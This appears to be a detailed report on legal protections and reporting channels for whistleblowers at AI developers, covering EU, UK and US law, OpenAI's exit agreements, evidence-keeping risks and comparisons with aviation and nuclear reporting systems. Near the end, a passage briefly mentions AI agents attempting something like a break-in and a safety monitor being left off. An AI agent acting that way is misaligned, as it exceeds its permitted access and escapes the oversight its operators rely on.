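The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including product safety and data protection. It covers employees, former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for helping them. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If an employer then harms someone who reported, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

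Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The European Commission originally proposed making most people report internally first, but the final directive only encourages this. An employee can go directly to the authorities without losing her protection.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act, and the version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the law, such as the rules for high-risk AI systems, so the date for whistleblowers appears unchanged. The EU's AI Office also opened its own channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them and reduce systemic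 risks, so skipping an evaluation could be a breach. A report about a danger that breaks no EU rule is harder to bring under the directive.

The directive works through national laws, which differ. Irish or French law probably protects an engineer in Dublin or Paris, but probably not a colleague in California who works on the same model, even if the company also sells it in Europe.

British law is older and in some ways more generous. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reports information that she reasonably believes shows, among other things, a crime, a failure to meet a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. She must also reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. The act covers failures outside Britain and breaches of foreign law, so an engineer at Google DeepMind in London could report that her employer had broken SB 53.

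A report to the employer has the lowest threshold for protection. To report to an approved regulator, the worker must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and falls within the regulator's field. Britain's list of approved regulators largely follows existing fields such as data protection and workplace safety, so someone worried that a model could help build a weapon may not find one that fits. If an employer dismisses a worker mainly because of a protected report, a tribunal can award unlimited compensation, and the worker needs no minimum length of service. For lesser punishments, the report only needs to have materially influenced the employer's decision.

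### One skipped evaluation and six recipients

Suppose the engineer works on safety testing at a large frontier developer. The company's published framework requires it to test, before release, whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. She learns from the test logs that the company released a model without running this test. The table shows which laws may protect her, depending on where she works and which of six recipients she tells.

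| Recipient | California | EU country | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53 and the general whistleblower law; Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is listed and may have misled investors | National law under the directive, if the omission also breaches the AI Act | Employment Rights Act, at its lowest threshold |
| Anonymous channel | The same laws, plus monthly updates under SB 53 | The same, with feedback within three months | Treated as a report to the employer |
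| Board | Probably the same laws as for a manager | Probably treated as an internal report | Probably treated as a report to the employer |
| Regulator | SB 53 and the general law; Dodd-Frank if she tells the SEC about a securities violation | The national authority or the AI Office | Only a suitable approved regulator, at a higher threshold |
| Rival's employee | No whistleblower law; labour law if they are acting together over working conditions | Probably none | Only under the strict tests for wider disclosure |
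| Journalist | No whistleblower law | If official reports failed, or in some emergencies | Only under the strict tests for wider disclosure |

In California, her strongest argument is that the company broke its own framework, and she should say so in her first message to her manager. If she writes only that the release was reckless, the company can later argue that she gave an opinion about risk and never reported a violation.

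The case would be much weaker if the test appeared only in an internal project plan. Skipping it might then break no law, and in California she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the release created a catastrophic risk. In New York or Britain she could rely on a less extreme danger. If the framework requires the test before release, the company's lawyers can also argue that it has not violated anything until it releases the model, even though a warning is most useful before then.

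An employee who reports through the anonymous channel has the same legal protection as one who reports to her manager, but anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. A manager who didn't know she wrote it can't have punished her for it, so she might have to prove that he guessed she was the author.

SB 53 doesn't name directors as recipients of an employee's protected report. A court would probably treat them as people with authority over her, since they can overrule every executive she works for, but no court is known to have decided this. If she uses the anonymous channel first, the company has to share her report with the directors within a quarter. Writing to them directly would be faster, but it's less certain that the law would protect her.

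Among American regulators, the attorney general is the safest choice because SB 53 names that office. The law also protects reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI warns that this may not include members of Congress. An engineer who calls her senator after seeing other whistleblowers testify could therefore be taking more risk than she realises.

Asking a friend at a rival company whether they ran the same test is the riskiest of the conversations that might seem harmless. Whistleblower laws don't recognise the friend as a recipient of a report, because he can't investigate or correct anything at the employee's company. Labour law would protect them if they campaigned together for better treatment of safety staff, but it is unlikely to protect the employee if she passes on confidential test results. Mikita Balesni's work with rival companies had a similar weakness, since it depended on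 OpenAI's permission and not on a statute.

American whistleblower law gives almost no protection to an employee who goes to a journalist, and the federal bill would not change that. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger laws, advise American legislators against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the country.

In the EU, an employee can go to the press if she has reported to the authorities, not just to her manager, and they did not act in time. She can also go to the press immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would not deal with the problem or protect her from retaliation.

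In Britain, an employee who has already complained to her employer can be protected if she then goes to the press, as long as she isn't acting for personal gain, believes the allegation is substantially true, and acts reasonably. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was and how the company had responded. Reporting internally first can therefore strengthen a London engineer's position if she later needs to go public, but it gives her colleague in San Francisco no right to talk to the press, even if managers repeatedly ignore her.

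## Contracts, confidentiality and the risks of keeping records

A law that protects an employee's report may not protect her from legal claims over what she signed or how she gathered her evidence. AI companies can restrain employees in at least six ways, and one exit agreement may combine several of them.

| Restraint | What it controls | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality terms | Almost anything non-public that she learned at work, often for life | Reports that a statute protects |
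| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism, even if it is true and relies on public facts | Reports that a statute protects, and some state limits on such terms |
| Share forfeiture | Pay she has already earned in shares, or her chance to sell them | Shares she has already sold |
| Trade-secret law | Information that is valuable because rivals lack it, even if she signed nothing | Confidential disclosure of suspected lawbreaking to an official or a lawyer |
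| Access rules | Which files and conversations are open to her | What she learned properly in her own job |
| Arbitration clause | Where she can bring a claim | Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims, and cases that government agencies bring themselves |

Arbitration replaces a public court with a private decision-maker. The public could read Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman only because Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went through a public court.

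An arbitrator can also act quickly. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir. Meta, Facebook's parent company, invoked the non-disparagement terms in her 2017 severance agreement. An emergency arbitrator, without deciding whether the book was accurate, ordered her to stop promoting it. Her publisher kept selling it, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee that April.

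### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Employees who signed had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur if they broke their obligations. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned) or the chance to sell it. The threat to equity seems to date from 2019, when OpenAI stopped being purely a nonprofit.

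The secrecy clause made the other terms more effective. Outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence for approval, and current staff couldn't learn from her what OpenAI would ask them to sign.

The post estimated that over 500 people may have signed the agreements. That figure came from an incomplete list of former staff, not from signed copies, and three people the post named as possible signatories replied that they had never signed. AIWI later cited the post as showing that the agreements had bound over 500 people, which the post did not establish.

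Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he didn't yet know what he would want to say, and that he was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he couldn't describe everything he had seen.

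Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked company documents. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed one of them, a set of incorporation papers, on 10 April 2023. Gizmodo described the leak as evidence that senior executives had approved the terms and that OpenAI had heavily pressured people to sign.

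A chief executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause, so the signature shows only that Altman could have known. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor. The judge refused to accept the brief that his declaration accompanied because it offered factual claims when she had to decide legal questions, so she never assessed whether his account was true.

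On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

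OpenAI did not release all former employees on the same terms. It told some by email that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but for others it lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One former employee noticed that he couldn't say publicly that OpenAI had released him, because he was still bound to hide that the agreement existed, and he had to ask HR for permission. Another pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email could legally change it.

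That second person, who had gone on to work at the evaluator METR, doubted that non-disparagement terms were the main thing keeping people quiet. She had since received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and she had always assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought ordinary confidentiality terms and informal pressure mattered more. A company might, for example, make life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. If she is right, the more important restraints remained after OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms, which were the most unusual one.

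Anthropic, like OpenAI, had put non-disparagement clauses in some of its exit agreements, and some people who signed believed they couldn't disclose them. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise left the law unchanged, so another developer could still offer similar terms. They add that the threat of a lawsuit can deter an employee even if the company would probably lose.

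### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July 2024, one or more OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they had filed over the agreements. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the agency, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive whistleblower rewards. They wanted the agency to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Whistleblower Network News reported that their law firm argued the terms might also violate Sarbanes-Oxley and federal trade-secret law.

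The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone from impeding a person's direct contact with SEC staff about a suspected breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, with an exception for certain information about a client's legal representation. If an employee contacts the SEC first, its staff may talk to her without asking her employer's lawyers for permission.

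The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up SEC rewards. The SEC also doesn't have to find anyone the company silenced. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 even though the SEC knew of no employee who had stayed quiet because of KBR's confidentiality form. So OpenAI couldn't fully answer the complaint by saying that it had never taken anyone's equity and had since changed its paperwork.

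ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the letter, warning of a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. In August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers would show whether the terms had stopped any particular report. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

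The SEC has announced no penalty against OpenAI, although it can investigate a company and close the case without telling the public. It penalised the retailer Foot Locker in May 2026, finding in *In re Foot Locker* (2026) that about 148 departing employees had signed improper separation agreements over four years. The law firm Troutman (2026) described this as the first such case under Paul Atkins, who became chair in April 2025, so the agency had evidently brought no such public case against OpenAI in his first year.

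Lawyers disagree about how seriously companies should now take the rule. Debevoise wrote in March 2026 that the SEC had de-emphasised it, while Troutman saw the Foot Locker order two months later as a sign of continuity with the previous leadership. One case in a year is weak evidence of continuity, but it shows that companies can't assume the agency has stopped enforcing the rule.

The rule's subject matter is a bigger limitation for AI employees because, like Sarbanes-Oxley, the rule doesn't help someone whose only worry is that a model is dangerous.

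### Notes, copies and company files

The engineer with the unfinished safety checks could keep evidence by writing down what she remembers, saving her own report, copying company files, or opening files that aren't part of her job. These four acts carry very different legal risks.

The safest record for an employee to keep is usually a written account of her own recollections. If she writes a dated note that the head of research told her on Tuesday to stop testing, she is recording something she witnessed and takes nothing from the company. But the note can still breach her confidentiality terms if she fills it with technical details or shows it to the wrong person.

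An employee who sends a copy of her own report to a personal email account could break company policy, even if she wrote every word. Her employer usually owns what she writes for work, and the report may quote confidential test results. The copy would be valuable because it would prove what she reported and when. A case number from the reporting channel offers some of the same proof while the text stays inside the company, because her lawyer can use the number to demand the original later.

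American courts have no single rule for employees who copy company files. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how the employee got the documents, whom she gave them to and why, how confidential and relevant they were, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. The court ruled against Kathy Niswander, who had given her lawyers confidential insurance files unrelated to her equal-pay claim.

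How much an employee copies also matters a great deal. Mary Cafasso copied about 11 gigabytes of files from the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems and argued that she was gathering evidence of fraud against the government. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected this defence in 2011, calling her copying "vast and indiscriminate", and she had to pay $300,000 towards the company's legal fees. The court did not decide whether it would excuse someone who took only what their claim reasonably required.

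Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the California bank BofI, copied files that he believed showed wrongdoing and reported to regulators. The bank sued him, but in 2017 a federal judge allowed him to argue that whistleblowing justified taking the files, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own suit against the bank.

Even a court sympathetic to employees may allow a prosecution. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled for a human resources executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages to support her sex discrimination claim. Five years later, in *State v. Saavedra*, the same court let prosecutors pursue criminal charges against a school board employee who had taken confidential records for her own lawsuit.

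None of these cases involved an AI developer, whose lawyers could argue that a single file might save a rival months of research. An engineer who copied one page of a test log would find that argument much easier to answer than a colleague who downloaded a whole project folder.

Opening files outside her role is the hardest conduct for an employee to defend, even if she copies nothing. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), an employee who had been denied a promotion searched his supervisor's desk and found confidential papers about planned layoffs. A federal appeals court held that age discrimination law didn't protect the search. Computer crime law may also apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal statute covers people who enter off-limits parts of a computer system, but not people who misuse information they were entitled to see. An employer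 can still dismiss someone for that misuse.

AI companies are putting more of their systems off limits to their own employees. Gülen (2025), summarising the Financial Times, described an OpenAI policy called "information tenting", under which only staff cleared for a project may work on it. While the company was developing its o1 model, only cleared staff could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI was worried about espionage, with good reason. But an employee who suspects a problem in a neighbouring project now has to either rely on second-hand information, which badly weakened Sutskever's memo, or break a rule to check it. Even an accident can cause trouble. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang and two colleagues over what the company called mishandling sensitive information. Wang had accidentally opened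 an executive's email before the dismissals.

### The immunity for trade secrets

Since 2016, federal law has let employees disclose trade secrets in a few situations. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, an employee is immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, she can also include a trade secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues for retaliation over such a report, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar safeguards. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, whom the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 does not cover.

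The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or friends at rival companies. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so an engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous can't rely on it. She probably can rely on it if her company skipped a test it had promised in its published framework, since SB 53 makes that a violation.

The immunity has two other limits. It applies to claims under trade-secret law, and its text doesn't mention claims for breaking a contract, so a company may still try to sue over a confidentiality agreement. It also doesn't protect unlawful access, so an employee who broke into a restricted folder would still be liable for that, even if she took what she found straight to the attorney general.

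Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company can still sue an employee it didn't notify, but it can't recover its legal fees or damages meant to punish the employee.

An employee may have to spend money defending herself against a lawsuit before a court accepts that the immunity protects her. Timothy Loftus, who worked for the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. He said he did this to expose unlawful practices. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade-secret claim because nothing yet established what the documents contained or how Loftus meant to use them. The judge also ordered Loftus to return the documents.

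### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google

Margaret Mitchell's case is the best-known dispute over an employee taking documents from an AI company. After Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, her co-lead on the ethical AI team, Mitchell searched her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021, saying its systems had detected someone using it to take thousands of files and share them with several outside accounts. Five weeks later it dismissed her, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies and of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

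Mitchell presented her dismissal as a response to her criticism. She said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

Both accounts could be true, because Google could have resented Mitchell's criticism and also caught her breaking a rule. Searching messages that Google had given her access to was probably the least risky thing she was accused of. Moving thousands of files outside the company would be far harder to defend, especially if they included colleagues' personal information. But Google never published a list of the files, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned Gebru, or whether Mitchell chose them carefully or copied everything. No court is known to have ruled on the matter. If she wanted evidence of discrimination, a lawyer could have demanded that Google preserve the messages, which would have given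 her a much better chance of keeping the argument on how Google treated Gebru.

### Leak tracing and anonymity

OpenAI reportedly uses a customised ChatGPT to find out who talks to reporters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relies on an article in The Information, the company's security team gives the tool the text of a news story. The tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever led OpenAI to a leaker.

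If the description is right, an anonymous source can't protect herself just by using a private phone and asking the reporter to leave out her name. The tool looks for the information itself, so it can work without access to her conversation with the reporter. If only eight people could open the document behind a story, the company has only eight people to question. Tighter access rules make that group smaller, and they can also bring innocent colleagues under suspicion, because an access list doesn't show who talked.

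The same method could work on a detailed report to OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line. There is no evidence that the company has used the tool this way, but it could reassure staff by banning such use in its policy on raising concerns.

AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases suggest that many insiders still think anonymity is worth having. Anonymity probably reduces their risk, though the collection can't show how often employers later identified them.

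### Private notes and company lawyers in a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, an employer can demand an employee's private notes, including those in a paper diary or on her own phone. Deleting them once she expects a case could hurt her more than anything in them, because a judge can penalise her and, if she meant to hide evidence, let the jury assume the notes were unfavourable to her. Notes she writes for her own lawyer to get legal advice are usually privileged, but the underlying facts are not, and she can still be questioned about them under oath.

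Messages to outside groups may not stay private either. AIWI notes that OpenAI has issued subpoenas to nonprofit critics. If an employee emailed her concerns to a campaign group, her employer could therefore obtain that email during a lawsuit to which neither she nor the group is a party.

Company lawyers can also give employees a false sense of security. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees can be privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, so if an in-house lawyer interviews the engineer about her complaint, the company can later give the lawyer's notes to a regulator or use them against her. She can't stop it, even if the lawyer was sympathetic. Careful lawyers explain this before the interview starts. She may also have trouble getting the notes for her own case.

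### Where insiders can get help

An independent lawyer has a duty to the employee and can review her contracts before she does anything hard to undo, such as copying a file. Once she has copied it, the lawyer can only try to limit the damage. AIWI's Contact Hub lists whistleblower lawyers who work for free. One of its partners, The Signals Network, supports whistleblowers and recommends getting legal and other help as early as possible, even for people who plan to stay anonymous.

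Three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection are known to have had legal support, and AIWI thinks the true number is higher. A lawyer can't prevent every loss, however. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

Support organisations can find an insider a lawyer, tell her what others in her position went through, and help her cope with the strain. But their staff may not be lawyers acting for her, so privilege may not cover what she tells them. The trade-secret immunity also applies to a disclosure to "an attorney", not to an adviser. Until she has a lawyer, she can describe her situation to them in general terms and leave out the technical details.

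## How results inside the company compare with going public

Nobody has followed a large group of AI employees from their first complaint to the final result, which would be the best way to compare internal reporting with going public. The nearest substitute is AIWI's case collection. AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and large technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026, choosing those about AI safety or frontier developers. Six of those 22 involve named people, and the other sixteen rest mostly on news stories with anonymous sources.

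### What AIWI's collection can show

AIWI's case details suggest that four of the six people named in its collection tried internal channels first. They list only external routes for Daniel Kokotajlo and for Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook. AIWI's summary of the findings also refers to a majority, but when it announced the collection, AIWI wrote that all six had tried internal channels first, which is too strong. It also wrote that some change at the company had followed in every case.

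The second claim depends on a very broad definition of change. AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect on the company, along with new product features and more transparent policies. A company that came under more scrutiny but did nothing in response would therefore count as changed.

Even when a company clearly acted, it can be hard to tell why. AIWI credits Lukasz Krupski's safety reports with contributing to Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles. But the American road safety regulator had opened its investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and Krupski's documents reached the public only in 2023. His evidence may well have helped, but the regulator might have obtained the recall without it. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies about them but did not ask the companies for their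 side.

The collection can't provide a success rate for either route. It misses complaints that managers resolved quietly, so it probably understates how often internal complaints succeed. It probably overstates the success of public disclosures, because researchers are more likely to find a leak that led to a Senate investigation than one that was quickly forgotten.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* gives an outcome for each anonymous case. Most of these outcomes are investigations, critical letters or bad publicity. AIWI describes only one case in which a company changed the practice an insider had exposed. In that case, Reuters reported in August 2025 on a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

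It is doubtful that the stories caused some of the other outcomes. AIWI lists about 600 layoffs and a restructuring at Meta among the consequences of a story about its disappointing Llama 4 model, but Meta might have done both anyway because the model was disappointing. Several sources also weren't employees of AI companies. One was a former Pentagon contracting official, and a different story relied largely on people who knew about a government cost-cutting programme.

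### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, recording 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work. About 43 percent of the cases involved governments, and the most common industry was intelligence.

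Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report internally. At least 25 made their last report to someone outside, so at least ten of the 15 who started internally eventually went outside. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly. The ranges reflect cases where the evidence was unclear. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

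Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample, though random, came from a list of famous people, and that every disclosure in it succeeded in some way. This could affect the results a lot. In the Ethics Resource Center's survey of ordinary American employees, only 3 percent of first reports went to someone outside the company, compared with half in this sample. The survey included a lot of minor misconduct, which explains part of the gap, but the 50 percent figure still doesn't show how employees normally behave. The retaliation figure may also be too high, because a dramatic dismissal helps to make a case famous.

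The finding that people move from internal to external reporting is more reliable. Beri and Baker note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern in a 2019 study of calls to a British advice line.

That pattern would be a serious problem at an AI company because it takes so long. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, and in those with a known end date it typically lasted about three years. A whistleblower could spend a year trying managers and then executives and still reach a regulator before the wrongdoing ended. The engineer with the unfinished safety checks may have a week before release. If she follows the usual path, she could reach the regulator long after the public has started using the model.

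AI lab employees may also be less certain than the whistleblowers, at least 90 percent of whom understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. An AI researcher may know exactly which test her company skipped without knowing whether the model is dangerous, and internal access rules can stop her from finding out.

Beri and Baker were mainly interested in how a government office could attract reports about AI. They recommend financial rewards, possibly larger than the 10 to 30 percent of penalties that the SEC pays, because AI employees who report may be giving up unusually well-paid careers. Only four people in their sample had used a process that could have paid them, so the case for rewards rests mostly on other research. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would also receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

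### Hotlines, lawsuits and fines

The largest study of internal reporting covers far more companies, though none of its results are about AI safety. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed American companies. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that the data ran from 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX, the hotline vendor that Anthropic also uses. The researchers measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them, then compared this with the company's later lawsuits and government fines.

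Companies with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and smaller fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, covering over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline clearly more than most.

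| Period after a one-standard-deviation increase in use | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9 percent fewer | 8.9 percent lower |
| Following three years | 6.9 percent fewer | 20.4 percent lower |

The reductions are modest for lawsuits and fairly large for settlements. They also support AIWI's warning that a company with very few reports may have a channel employees distrust rather than a clean record. The researchers found no evidence that active hotlines were associated with more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who fear that encouraging complaints will produce whistleblowers.

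Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits. If the amount of misconduct were the only cause, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. But good management could still explain the result, since well-run companies might both encourage reports and get sued less. Companies that actively used their reporting systems were also more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. An executive who bought a hotline and changed nothing else would probably see a smaller benefit than these results suggest.

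Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. Most hotline reports are about matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, where an injured person can often sue. But a weak test for dangerous capabilities may injure nobody for years, and during that time a lab could ignore an employee's warning about it without being sued.

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes tested the hotlines himself by sending nearly 250 companies four inquiries about possible misconduct, covering accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong website. About 10 percent failed to respond in good time.

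Most hotlines did answer, which is evidence against the view that companies set them up and ignore them. *The Difficulty of Being Good*, a working paper (Soltes, 2018), adds that 13 percent of companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, and that companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. When Soltes asked the bribery question, companies whose financial controls were probably weak sometimes told him it was fine to go ahead, and didn't ask him for more details.

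A company may reply promptly to a report and still not investigate it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose colleagues had received more than seven hotline calls over two years about what turned out to be a theft scheme. The manager said the company lost over $100,000 and might have lost only $7,000 if someone had followed up on the first call.

Nobody has published a test like this of AI companies' reporting channels. It would take few resources and reveal more than another comparison of written policies. Ideally with the board's permission, a tester could submit a report about a skipped evaluation and see whether Compliance classifies it as misconduct, who contacts her, and whether anyone asks for the test logs.

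Outside reports also have measurable effects in other industries. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used whistleblower cases obtained from the US government. Companies that faced allegations then misreported their finances less than comparable companies did, and became less aggressive about avoiding tax. The difference lasted at least two years. The comparison group makes this fairly good evidence, but these companies faced detailed accounting rules and a regulator that could punish them. AI companies mostly don't yet face comparable rules or enforcement, at least for dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

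In ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), the accounting researcher Call says that whistleblowers are often most useful after a regulator has started investigating. An employee who kept good records may therefore be able to help even if someone else reported first.

The hotline figures and the figures for outside reports are too different to show which kind of reporting works better. The hotline study measures lawsuits across a thousand companies, while the study of outside reports measures accounting at companies that an employee had already accused.

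### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

AI employees often have a disagreement to report rather than a crime, and most hotlines are poorly suited to disagreements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure designed for them, in which an employee who disagrees with an official position on a technical matter can file a "differing professional opinion".

The employee sets out the disagreement in writing. The agency appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the original decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel studies the issue, interviews the employee and writes a report. A senior manager then makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal to a more senior official. If the employee agrees, the agency can publish the file after removing sensitive information. A separate procedure lets employees attach an objection to a document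 while it is still a draft.

Michael Peck, who had been the agency's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, believed that newly studied earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. He objected to a draft document in 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. The panel disagreed with him, he lost his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running.

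Peck did not get the decision changed. But people who hadn't made the decision answered his arguments on their merits, and he was still working for the agency when his report became public. Even this process did not keep the dispute inside the agency, because the Associated Press obtained and published his arguments a few weeks before the appeal ended.

Unlike Peck, an OpenAI employee with a safety concern can't help choose the reviewers or appeal their decision. A company could allow both without revealing any secrets, because the reviewers could all be its own staff.

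The comparison is limited because Peck worked for a regulator, which loses no money when it shuts a plant, while executives at an AI company would be ruling on an objection to their own product. Peck's case also took months. A panel would need to decide much faster, and the company would have to hold the release until it did, or the employee would win her argument too late.

### Confidential reports from pilots

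Aviation offers a model for warnings that need to reach several companies. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots. United's internal reporting system had worked, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

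The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA reads each report, may call the reporter with questions, and removes identifying details before adding it to a public database. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, and the reporter can use that part as proof of filing. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA can alert the people responsible.

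Pilots have a good reason to take part, because the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Employees of frontier developers have nothing similar. After the Hugging Face break-in, an engineer at a rival company who had seen her own agents try something like it had no neutral body to tell. She could have lost her job for calling a friend at OpenAI. A body like NASA could have passed on the technical lesson without naming her employer. A promise of leniency might also encourage people to admit that they had left a monitor switched off.

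Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of airliners fly every day and a report with the identifying details removed could be about almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of a strange incident could identify both the company and the few people who knew about it. The recipient might have to share some reports only with other developers' security teams.

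NASA's system also isn't meant to settle arguments. It can't order an airline to do anything, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. An engineer who thinks her company's whole approach to safety is too weak would get more from a panel like the nuclear regulator's.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

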